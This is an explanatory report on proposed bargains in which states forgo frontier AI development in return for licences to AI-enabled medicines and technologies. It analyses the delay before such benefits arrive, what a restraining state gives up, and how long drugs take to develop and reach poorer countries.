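# The Delay Between Giving Up Frontier AI and Receiving AI-Enabled Medicines and Technologies

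## The bargain of AI restraint now for discoveries later

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Only a few companies can afford to train them, and most of those companies are in the United States and China. Since 2023 researchers have drafted several international agreements to limit who may build such systems, because they worry that a future one could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control. A state that might otherwise have built frontier AI would give up a good deal under such an agreement. One way to compensate it for not building its own is to give it a share of what frontier AI produces elsewhere, such as new medicines.

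A state that agrees not to develop frontier AI is a *restraining state*. It would promise not to train models above some agreed size, not to let companies on its territory do so, and to let inspectors check. A *developer state* goes on developing frontier AI and promises to share what comes of it. (The term has nothing to do with "developing countries".)

The developer state might give the restraining state a licence, meaning permission to make, buy or use a protected discovery on agreed terms. Suppose a laboratory in the developer state uses AI to find a drug for dementia and patents it. Without a licence, if the patent is in force in the restraining state, a factory there cannot legally copy the drug, and hospitals must pay what the owner asks, if the owner sells to them at all. With a licence, a local firm could make the drug and pay a royalty, or the health service could buy it at a fixed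 price. The same applies to a new battery or crop. But a licence to make a medicine is useless until the medicine exists, and it usually doesn't exist yet when the two states sign their agreement.

### Who has proposed paying for restraint

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes three commitments for the United States, its allies and most other states willing to join. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and keep non-members from obtaining dangerous systems, mainly by controlling exports of AI chips. The shared benefits are meant partly to compensate members for the burdens of the other two commitments. O'Keefe suggests that states might choose from benefits such as subsidised access to frontier models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, training and cash.

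Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposed using access to advanced chips to induce states to regulate frontier AI. An international agency would promote research and access while checking that states regulate properly, and a state without certified regulation could not import the most advanced chips. The biggest training runs would ideally happen inside a joint project of the United States and its allies.

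*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) is the fullest survey of the options. It defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Some people want benefit-sharing to help poorer countries grow, and some want it so that those countries can steer their own technology. Others want it because it could draw states into agreements on AI safety, which is the only one of these motives that concerns a bargain. The paper sorts what a state could share into resources for building AI (chips, data, talent), access to finished AI systems, and money.

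A licence to a discovery does not fit neatly under any of those headings. The best reason to choose one over chips or cash is safety. O'Keefe warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state break the agreement "but still walk away with shared assets", such as computing hardware or the trained models. Dennis and colleagues likewise list wider access to dangerous systems among the risks of sharing. A dementia drug cannot be used to build frontier AI, so the developer state can share it with a rival it would never trust with a data centre, but the rival has to wait for the drug to be developed.

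### The nuclear precedent

O'Keefe and Belfield both borrow from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1 January 1967. All other states that join pledge not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) and to accept inspections (Article III). In return, Article IV says that all parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and undertake to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for it (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*).

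The timing of benefits is a major weakness of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a model for AI. Civilian reactors were already running when states signed the treaty in 1968, so a state that gave up the bomb could see what it would get in return. A state that gives up frontier AI in return for future medicines is relying on discoveries that nobody has made yet. Even with the nuclear treaty, O'Keefe notes, some in the Global South feel that the International Atomic Energy Agency's benefit programmes fell short of their aspirations.

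The other trouble is that the nuclear treaty separates the weapon from the power station, and with AI there is much less to separate. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, rests on three differences:

- AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy.
- AI has no scarce ingredient like plutonium. Chips come closest, and smugglers have reportedly moved advanced ones into China on a large scale.
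- A state either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, while somewhat better AI is just somewhat more valuable.

O'Keefe concedes the point about usefulness. Belfield has a fairly good reply on scarcity, that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies in the world, while each of the goods under international nuclear export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. That bears on whether anyone could enforce restraint, but states would still give up so much by restraining AI because it has so many uses. A state without nuclear weapons can still have an ordinary economy, including nuclear reactors, while a state without frontier AI may be behind in many industries at once.

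### Some stop, or all stop

Proposals differ on whether anybody keeps going, and the whole idea of sharing later discoveries depends on the answer.

In a *partial stop*, some states hold back while developer states continue working on frontier AI, so discoveries keep coming. O'Keefe's and Belfield's schemes come close to this. Both require regulation and exclude states that refuse, but neither requires every recipient to renounce frontier AI altogether, as the pure form of the bargain would in return for discoveries.

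In a *full stop*, nobody continues. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted one at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades. The limits rest on the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model:

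- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the coalition prohibits training.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, it must approve and monitor the training.
- Below 10<sup>22</sup>, anyone may train freely.

Belfield puts GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twenty times the limit. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's AI and would exempt safe, narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Researchers could still make discoveries by working with existing models and training small specialised ones, but they would miss any that only a stronger model could have found. There may be fewer new medicines to share, and no developer state to share them. Scher and colleagues give one sentence to the inducements for joining, which are security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, before turning to sanctions and visa bans.

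Some drafts fall in between. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals whose lowest thresholds range from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Several add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may build frontier AI. All national programmes at the frontier then stop, but discovery continues because the laboratory takes over the developer state's role. Such a plan has much the same effect as a partial stop on when medicines arrive.

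### The timing problem

Take the simplest partial stop, with one restraining state and one medicine. The years below are invented for the example.

| Year | What happens | Loss to the restraining state that year | Gain from the licence that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agreement takes effect and the state closes its frontier programme | *c* | 0 |
| 3 | A laboratory in the developer state uses AI to find a promising compound | *c* | 0 |
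| 12 | The medicine comes into use in the restraining state under the licence | *c* | *b* |
| 17 | The medicine would have come into use there anyway | *c* | 0 |

Here *c* is the state's loss from a year without frontier AI, and *b* is its gain from a year of having the medicine. The loss starts immediately and recurs every year, while the gain starts in year 12 and stops in year 17.

It stops because most medicines reach most countries eventually. The owner starts selling there, or the price falls, or the patent runs out and other firms make copies. Call the date when the product comes into use under the agreement the *arrival date*, *A*, and the date when the same product would have come into use without any agreement the *default arrival date*, *D*. The licence is worth only the time between them:

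value of the licence = *b* × (*D* − *A*), or zero if *D* is no later than *A*.

In the example that is five years of benefit, against seventeen years of cost by the time the default date comes round. To break even over those seventeen years, a year of the medicine would have to be worth 3.4 times as much as a year of frontier AI, and that is before marking the later years down for being late or doubtful. A negotiator who credits the licence with the whole value of the medicine, for ever, is overstating it badly. (A lower price fits the same scheme. For a patient who could not have afforded the drug at launch, the default arrival date is the day it becomes affordable.)

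More medicines increase the benefit. If one arrives every year from year 12, each with its own five-year window, the state has five windows open at once from year 16, but it still has none in the first twelve years. The state also gets whatever safety the agreement brings, and may get it quickly, so *c* is best read as the loss that remains after counting that safety. The licence is meant for states that safety alone would not persuade.

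Dennis and colleagues raise a version of the default-date problem when they warn that benefit-sharing may be redundant if markets would spread AI's benefits widely and quickly anyway. They note that software spreads more easily than physical technology, and that people in most countries can already use the main chatbots. Medicines need factories, approvals and clinics, so the gap between *A* and *D* could be long, especially in poor countries. A longer gap makes the licence more valuable, but it is still likely to be worth least to the states whose restraint matters most. The states with the most frontier AI to give up are mostly rich or large, and their patients would probably have been among the first to get the medicine anyway. As of January 2025, Dennis and colleagues counted the United States and China as the main frontier states, with companies in France, Canada and the United Arab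 Emirates in pursuit.

Under a full stop, the sum can be negative. The default arrival date assumes there is no agreement, so frontier AI development continues and may lead to the medicine sooner. If the full stop delays the discovery itself, the medicine arrives after the default date, and no licence can make up the difference.

Because of this delay, some designs add an *interim payment*, meaning money, goods or access that the restraining state receives while it waits for the main benefit. The developer state's reliability also matters a great deal, because it would have to keep its word for a decade or more after getting what it wanted.

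### Where things stand in late 2026

No such bargain appears to be under negotiation as of early December 2026. Governments are discussing limits on AI and ways to spread its benefits, but public accounts of those talks do not describe either as a condition of the other.

The broadest effort is at the United Nations. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Barbados by urging member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Agreement on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements could be a starting point, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Guterres had already dismissed voluntary pauses that are "isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied", as reported in Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails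 for AI* (2026).

The Barbados summit did discuss sharing the benefits of AI, but its proposals had little to do with restraint. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, and the closing declaration called for more investment in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A government that takes this view would want a lot in return for giving up frontier AI.

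In the United States, senior figures at Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press on (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). In September, President Donald Trump had a group of technology executives sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. Lawmakers also introduced a bill that month to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). The bill would impose restraint through domestic law, without any foreign state paying for it.

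Washington and Beijing, the two capitals that matter most, have held talks on AI, but neither has offered to stop developing frontier AI. At a September summit they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to discuss the technology's "risks and benefits" (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Before the follow-up meeting in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, though Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*). After Shenzhen, Bessent announced a further understanding that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions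 should involve humans, Bessent says*). The two governments still disagreed over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

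## What a state gives up when it stops frontier AI development

The yearly loss *c* from giving up frontier AI combines several losses, not all of which start in year 0. Investment and skilled people begin to leave almost at once. Over the next few years, the state loses control over the AI systems that its ministries and firms depend on, and with it some military and bargaining power. It also gives up the option of building frontier AI later, because returning gets more expensive the longer it stays out. The total loss depends mostly on whether the state was ever likely to build frontier AI.

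### Investment and people, from the first year

Most of the money in frontier AI goes into data centres. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the cost of a campus that draws one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear power station, at $41 billion. Five American companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together invested about $97 billion in capital projects in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, and they are projected to invest more than $800 billion in 2026. A state that prohibits large training runs would quickly lose its share of such spending, since companies can redirect money they haven't yet committed.

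Investors can put the money they would have spent on frontier AI into something else, though, so the country loses only the difference in returns. It could even come out ahead if the boom ends badly. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, the five companies' spending in 2026 would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time, and the people financing it risk being left with outdated equipment.

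People are harder to replace. Researchers who want to work on frontier models can move to a developer state within months, taking much unwritten know-how with them. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), describes a cycle in which computing infrastructure attracts skilled people, whose breakthroughs justify more infrastructure. In a state that stops, this cycle would probably reverse.

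### Control and military weight, within a few years

A hospital or tax office would notice no change on the first day, because its existing models would still work. As better models came out abroad, the state's institutions would switch to them. After two or three years, a foreign company, or the government that regulates it, could set the terms for much of the country's work. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list reasons why a provider might restrict access, including sanctions, export controls, a change of company policy and a wish to keep scarce computing capacity for other uses. A state cannot prepare for such restrictions by stockpiling AI capabilities, as it can with oil.

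Hosting data centres only partly reduces a state's dependence on foreign AI companies. If Microsoft builds one in Kenya, it is still largely foreign-operated, and a model running there falls behind unless the provider keeps updating it. The state could also lose tax revenue. If AI shifts income from wages to the profits of foreign companies, the state loses the tax on those wages and might collect none on the profits.

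Armed forces that rely on a foreign model could lose it in a crisis. Even a few months' lag might matter in computer security. A state that stops frontier development could always run the latest *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. According to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, the best of these for computer security is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 used fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. A rival whose model is half a year ahead may find security flaws that GLM-5.3 cannot.

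The loss of bargaining power is less tangible. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the countries with the most advanced developers have the first claim on setting the rules for AI. A state that stops gives up that claim, along with much of its leverage over the developer state whose promise it relies on.

### What the state keeps

A state that stops developing frontier AI can still use capable AI systems. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a cap on the computing power used in training, similar to the one Scher and colleagues drafted, and expects that states could go on using systems at least as powerful as today's. These systems would keep improving under the cap, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same computing power. A state that stops frontier development could therefore buy access to foreign models, download open-weight ones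 and train smaller models of its own.

A state that relied on downloaded open-weight models would be months behind the best publicly available closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

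These figures may understate how far open-weight models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they did not release.

A state that relies on downloaded models also depends on China, which releases the best ones. If China stopped frontier development, its laboratories would have no new frontier models to publish, and everyone who relied on them, including China, would have to fall back on American open models, which are about three months further behind. The United States could also restrict its own open models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions that the US government debated a ban on open weights this summer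 and decided against it.

### The case that using AI is enough

Some people would say that a state loses little by stopping frontier AI development, because most of AI's value comes from using it, and the state can keep doing that. Most countries that got rich using electricity, for example, didn't invent the dynamo.

Recent evidence gives this view some support. Mozilla, which has a stake in the answer because it campaigns for open software, compared models by the length of task they can complete. It found that open-weight models reach a given length about 4.4 months after closed ones, and that both kinds can handle tasks under eight hours. The gap used to be much wider. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives the open-weight Llama 2 a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3, also open-weight, scored 94.1 against 95.5 for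 GPT-4o.

The newsletter Interconnects makes a good case that followers are always catching up, because closed models keep opening up more valuable tasks, which open models only later make cheap. A bank can tolerate getting its coding assistant four months late, but it is less clear whether an air force can tolerate the same delay.

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. The winner gets a payoff *A*, which includes the value of both having built AGI and using it. The loser gets *B*, the value of adopting what the winner built. In these terms, the disagreement is about the size of *A* − *B*, and people who think using AI is enough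 believe it is small.

For ordinary commercial purposes, at today's lags, they are probably right. But Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a sharp break from existing AI, so being four months behind on chatbots is weak evidence about *A* − *B* after that break. *B* is also available only while the winner chooses to sell.

### Three kinds of state

The RAND model offers each country a choice between a normal pace and a faster one. It is easy to add the choice of stopping. Suppose a state would win with probability *p* if it stayed in the race. Leaving aside the risks and expense of the race itself, it can expect *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B* by staying in, and *B* by dropping out, so

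cost of stopping = *p* × (*A* − *B*).

If winning were worth 100 and adopting 60, to use invented figures, a state with a 30% chance of winning would give up 12 on average by stopping. A state with a 2% chance would give up 0.8, and a state with no chance would give up nothing. The chance of winning also largely determines how much a state's promise to stop is worth to everyone else, because they benefit only if the state might otherwise have built frontier AI. States that would lose little by stopping therefore have little to offer others.

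China is the clearest example of a state close to the frontier. By Epoch AI's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The gap looks smaller on other measures. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a 2.7% difference between the two countries' best models, a figure from Stanford University's AI Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro also beat the seven-month average, trailing by three months. China's weakness is hardware. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 10% of the world's AI computing power has gone there since 2022, compared with 72% to the United States. Even so, China would give up a real chance of leading if it stopped. Washington would want a promise to stop from China more than from any other state, because American companies and officials often cite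 Chinese competition as the reason they can't slow down.

Britain, France, Germany and South Korea are middle powers with some capacity. In 2025 the European Union had less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI computing power, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. They add that all the major AI data centres publicly reported in Europe together appear to have less of it than a single Amazon site in Indiana. The European think tank interface doubts that Europe has enough frontier laboratories to fill the big computing sites it is planning. A middle power that stops mostly gives up the ability to start a serious programme later, alone or with others, if American terms become intolerable. That ability can be valuable even if it is never used, so the state gives up more than the formula suggests.

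Most states have no realistic prospect of building a frontier model. A one-gigawatt data center campus costs several times Barbados's annual GDP. Barbados would give up almost nothing by promising not to build frontier AI, and the promise would hardly change anyone else's plans. It also would not get the full value of *B*. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems, and that poorer ones often lack the infrastructure and education to do so.

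A promise from such a state can still have value. If the state has cheap power and land, a foreign company trying to escape the agreement could build there, so a promise not to host large training runs would close a loophole. Finke also worries that a state outside the agreement that is far behind could acquire enough chips to catch up. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that India could demand a share of AI's benefits because it is a large market for American technology companies, but that leverage comes from India's customers, not from restraint.

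If states are paid according to what they give up, a middle power has a reason to start a frontier programme so that it can be paid to end it.

### Coming back later

A state might accept these losses more easily if it could resume frontier development later. Its ability to do so depends heavily on how fast it can build data centres, and estimates of that speed vary greatly.

Finke recommends that states give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build. A state outside the agreement, previously well behind, could buy enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and start building a data centre for them. Members would need to be free to respond before it overtook them. Four months is fairly short, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. The reasoning assumes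 that members cannot reliably predict or prevent such a build-up, and that construction doesn't get faster.

Four months is a record build time. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* (2024) gives a similar figure, 122 days, for the Colossus supercomputer, which xAI and Nvidia built in the United States. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* and the Carnegie report both show that other projects take much longer.

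| Project | Time | Estimate from |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest frontier data centre so far | about 4 months | Finke |
| Fastest planned one-gigawatt site | 12 months | Finke |
| Large tracked sites, from start of construction to one gigawatt | 1 to 3.6 years | Epoch AI |
| 100-megawatt site, from approval to first operation: United Arab Emirates | 22 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The same: United States | 24 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
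| The same: United Kingdom | 34 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The same: South Korea | 40 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| The same: Germany | 42 months | Phillips-Robins and colleagues |

The national figures leave out the search for a site, the early permits, and the roughly one year it takes to reach full capacity. They also cover sites that are now too small for frontier training. The usual obstacle is electricity. A new data centre in Germany can wait up to seven years for a grid connection. Companies in a hurry install their own gas turbines, but GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, has sold out through 2028.

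The computing capacity a state would need to catch up keeps growing after it stops. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, draws 1,246 megawatts by Epoch AI's count, and matching it today would cost roughly $50 billion at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the amount of new AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If that continued, two years after a state stopped, the world would be adding six times as much each quarter as when it stopped, and after five years nearly a hundred times as much.

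Growth like that probably can't last five years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each increase in scale takes longer to prepare, because developers who once rented a few chips later had to buy tens of thousands and now need new data centres and chip factories. A slower frontier is easier to catch, but the returning state has to go through the same long preparations, and its experienced researchers may have been working abroad for years. It could use open-weight models, so it would not start from nothing. It would also have less ground to make up if everyone had stopped than if only some had.

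The right to leave is therefore much more useful to some states than to others. A state close to the frontier that had kept its data centres running permitted models could use them for training again soon after its four months' notice ended. Germany, if it had to start with a newly approved site, would wait another three and a half years before it could even switch on the first chips.

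## How long a discovery takes to reach the people who need it

A licensed medicine typically takes about fifteen years to develop. Getting it from the country that first approved it to patients in the restraining state can then take from a few months to a decade. A generous licence can greatly shorten this second delay, but it does not shorten the trials.

### Before anyone takes the drug

Development usually starts with a *target*, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that researchers think drives a disease. For zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill now under review in the United States, the target is the protein TYK2. Researchers can't know for certain whether they chose a good target until patients take the drug many years later.

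Chemists then look for a compound that acts on the target. Nimbus Therapeutics assessed more than 13,000 compounds by computer to find zasocitinib, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The first compounds they find are usually weak, so chemists make and test variants, often for years, until they have one that is strong enough, survives digestion and does not affect other proteins. Toxicologists give that compound to animals, normally a rodent and a larger species, to learn which organs it damages and at what dose.

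Companies commonly allow five or six years for the work before human trials and expect about one project in three to reach them. Laboratory work determines how long this stage takes, so it is the easiest stage for AI to speed up.

### Fifteen candidates for every approval

The sizes and lengths of the phases come from a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) outline, relayed by AIAIAI.FYI. The success rates come from Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?*, which draws on industry-wide data for 2014 to 2023. Each figure in the last column is the product of the success rates for that stage and all later ones.

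| Stage | What it tests | People | Usual length | Share that succeed | Chance of approval on entering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | 47% | 6.7% |
| Phase II | First signs of effect, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 28% | 14% |
| Phase III | Confirmed effect, safety at scale | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 55% | 51% |
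| Regulatory review | Whether the evidence justifies sale | None | Under a year | 92% | 92% |

A medicine entering Phase I has a 6.7% chance of approval, or about one in fifteen. This is the product of the success rates for the three trial phases and regulatory review (0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92). Of 1,000 candidates, 470 get through Phase I, 132 through Phase II and 72 through Phase III, and regulators approve 67. Phase II has the lowest success rate because it is usually the first real test of whether acting on the drug's target treats the disease.

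Drug candidates used to have a better chance of approval. A 2014 analysis put it at 10.4%, according to Chancellor (2024), writing for the data company Citeline. The success rate has changed most in Phase I, falling from over 75% in 2006–08 to under 40% in the latest figures. Norstella, Citeline's parent company, blames harder diseases and crowded markets. Companies also use early biological signals to drop weak drugs sooner. Some of these failures do patients little harm, since a company may abandon a drug that works because a rival's drug works better. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before.

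The 6.7% figure is rough because it multiplies success rates from different groups of drugs. The medicines in Phase III in 2014 had passed Phase I years earlier, when passing was easier. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) criticises this method as biased and instead compares the number of drugs that companies put into Phase I with the number that the FDA approved. The FDA's outline gives quite different rates for each phase, with about 70% of drugs passing Phase I, 33% passing Phase II and 25 to 30% passing Phase III. Those rates still multiply to 6 or 7%, so the overall rate seems more reliable than the rate for any one phase.

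A restraining state with a licence to a named compound in Phase I has a one-in-fifteen chance of seeing it approved, compared with about one in two for a compound in Phase III. If failures were independent, the state would need ten Phase I compounds for an even chance of at least one approval, and 34 for a 90% chance. It would need more if several compounds shared a target, since they could all fail for the same reason.

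### Why the trials take ten years

The median length of clinical development reached 10 years in 2025, according to IQVIA (2026), a company that sells health data and runs trials for drug makers. Roland notes that this matches the highest median of the past decade. The example timetable for the bargain is therefore slightly optimistic, since it allowed nine years from finding a compound to using it.

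The FDA's phase lengths add up to less than seven years even at the slow end. Much of the remaining time passes between trials, while a company analyses the results, decides whether to go on, raises money, agrees the next design with regulators and signs up hospitals. These gaps grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Companies may also run more than one trial within a phase.

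Finding patients is often the slowest part of a trial. Generate Biomedicines is testing GB-0895, an antibody for severe asthma, in two Phase III trials of 786 people each. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the first patient received a dose in January 2026, the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028, and the main results should follow between late 2028 and early 2029. Recruitment should therefore take at least two of the roughly three years. Generate used AI to optimise the antibody, but that doesn't speed up recruitment. In an earlier report, *Stabilization and improvement seen in multiple key biopharma R&D metrics*, the IQVIA Institute called enrolment the largest opportunity to shorten trials.

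Hospitals are short of capacity too. Bain & Company, a consultancy, reports that trial timelines have grown by more than a third in a decade and that more than half of trial sites lack the staff time they need. Bain wrote the report with OpenAI and recommends AI as the remedy, so it has some interest in the problem looking large.

Then the trial has to last long enough for the drug's effect on the disease to show. The trials of zasocitinib could measure clear skin at week 16. Patients in the Phase III trial of rentosertib, a drug for scarring of the lungs, are treated for a year. A trial of a drug to prevent dementia may have to follow healthy people for several years before enough of them fall ill to show a difference, and more money or computing won't make them fall ill sooner.

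Running the phases one after another is partly a choice. In 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech went from the published genetic sequence of the coronavirus to an authorised vaccine in eleven months. They overlapped the phases, and manufacturers began producing doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. They also had tens of thousands of willing volunteers and an infection spreading fast enough for trials to produce results within months, a combination few diseases offer. Because 72% of drugs that enter Phase II fail, overlapping the phases also means spending Phase III money on many drugs that would otherwise have been dropped.

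### Faster routes through the regulator

The FDA normally aims to decide on a new drug within ten months of accepting its application. It aims for six months under *priority review*, which is for drugs that would be a significant improvement. Zasocitinib has this status. The FDA accepted its application in September 2026 and should decide in the first quarter of 2027. Priority review saves four months out of fifteen years, and even an instant decision would save less than a year.

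*Accelerated approval* can save much more time because it shortens the trials. The FDA accepts an early sign that probably predicts a benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and lets the company sell the drug while collecting evidence on survival. For a disease that progresses slowly, this can make the drug available years earlier. If the early sign turns out to be wrong, patients have taken a useless drug and the FDA may withdraw it. If it does, a restraining state that had counted the drug as a benefit received would have to give it up.

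Regulators have several schemes to speed up drug development, and the IQVIA Institute describes these efforts as prominent in 2025, but development still got slower that year. The schemes help particular drugs, but across the industry they haven't made up for slow enrolment and longer gaps between trials.

### From the first approval to poorer countries

An FDA approval has no legal force in Zambia, so the company or a local partner has to apply to Zambia's own regulator, which may have a small staff and a long queue. Many companies never apply. Most drug makers have policies to seek approval only where they ran trials, and nearly half of essential medicines remain unregistered in the countries with the most disease, according to an Access to Medicine Foundation report covered by Health Policy Watch. Even when companies had tested a drug in poorer countries and the FDA had approved it, those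 countries were less likely than richer ones to authorise it within five years, according to a study described in AJMC (2025).

Big international buyers usually want a further quality check, such as *prequalification*, in which the World Health Organization (WHO) examines a product's data and the factory that makes it. Many national regulators also rely on the result. Someone then has to make enough of the drug, find the money to buy it, ship it, clear it through customs and train nurses to give it. Licensing a local manufacturer adds steps at first, because the firm has to learn the process, show that its copy matches the original and get its own approval.

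Wouters and Kuha (2024), in *Low- and middle-income countries experienced delays accessing new essential medicines, 1982–2024*, measured how long all this takes. They collected launch dates in 75 countries for most of the medicines on the WHO's essential list that had first come into use since 1982. They then estimated the median wait between a medicine's first launch anywhere and its launch in each group of countries. Their technique, the Kaplan–Meier method, also counts medicines that have not yet reached a country, which would otherwise drop out and make the waits look too short. Healthcare Economist's *How long does it take for new pharmaceuticals to reach* (2024) gives the results:

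| Country group | Median wait after first launch anywhere |
|---|---|
| High-income | 2.7 years |
| Upper-middle-income | 4.5 years |
| Lower-middle-income | 6.9 years |
| Low-income | 8.0 years |

The gap between richer and poorer countries hardly changed over the four decades.

These waits are a fair guide to the default arrival date. If a licence worked perfectly, and a medicine reached the restraining state on the day of its first launch anywhere, a typical high-income state would gain 2.7 years of use and a typical low-income state would gain eight. The five-year window in the earlier example would suit a middle-income country, but it is nearly twice what a country like France or South Korea could expect. China already gets many drugs before anyone else. Of the 79 new active substances launched in 2025, the IQVIA Institute counts 30 that were launched only in China.

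Launch is a generous measure of when a drug arrives, because a drug counts as launched even if only one private clinic sells it. People who can't afford the launch price may have to wait until the patent expires. A patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before human trials start, so a new drug often has about ten years of protection left when it goes on sale. If arrival instead means the date when people can afford the drug, a licence that cuts the price is worth considerably more to both rich and poor countries.

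### Two HIV medicines, a generation apart

In 1996 doctors in rich countries began treating HIV widely with combinations of three drugs, and deaths from AIDS there fell sharply. The treatment cost more than $10,000 a year. Seven years later, at the end of 2003, only about 100,000 of the some four million people in sub-Saharan Africa who needed it were receiving it. Treatment spread after that mostly because Indian manufacturers sold copies of the drugs for a few hundred dollars a year, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria and the American programme PEPFAR paid for them.

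Lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents almost all HIV infections, arrived much faster. The FDA approved it for prevention in June 2025, and it reached Eswatini and Zambia that November. The Global Fund's *Prevention Breakthrough* (2026) calls it the first HIV-prevention innovation to reach rich and poorer countries in the same year.

The rollout was quick because people started the slow steps early. Gilead Sciences, the drug's developer, granted royalty-free licenses to six generic manufacturers eight months before the American approval, according to ABC News' *Generic HIV prevention drug arrives in Zambia* (2026). AVAC (2025), an HIV-prevention advocacy group, records that the WHO prequalified Gilead's version in October 2025 under a new shortened procedure and that South Africa approved it later that month. Gilead had meanwhile applied for approval in eight other African countries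 and agreed to supply up to two million people at no profit until the generic manufacturers could take over, according to Pharmafile's *Gilead announces first shipments of HIV prevention drug to Eswatini and Zambia*. PEPFAR and the Global Fund had committed to buying the drug.

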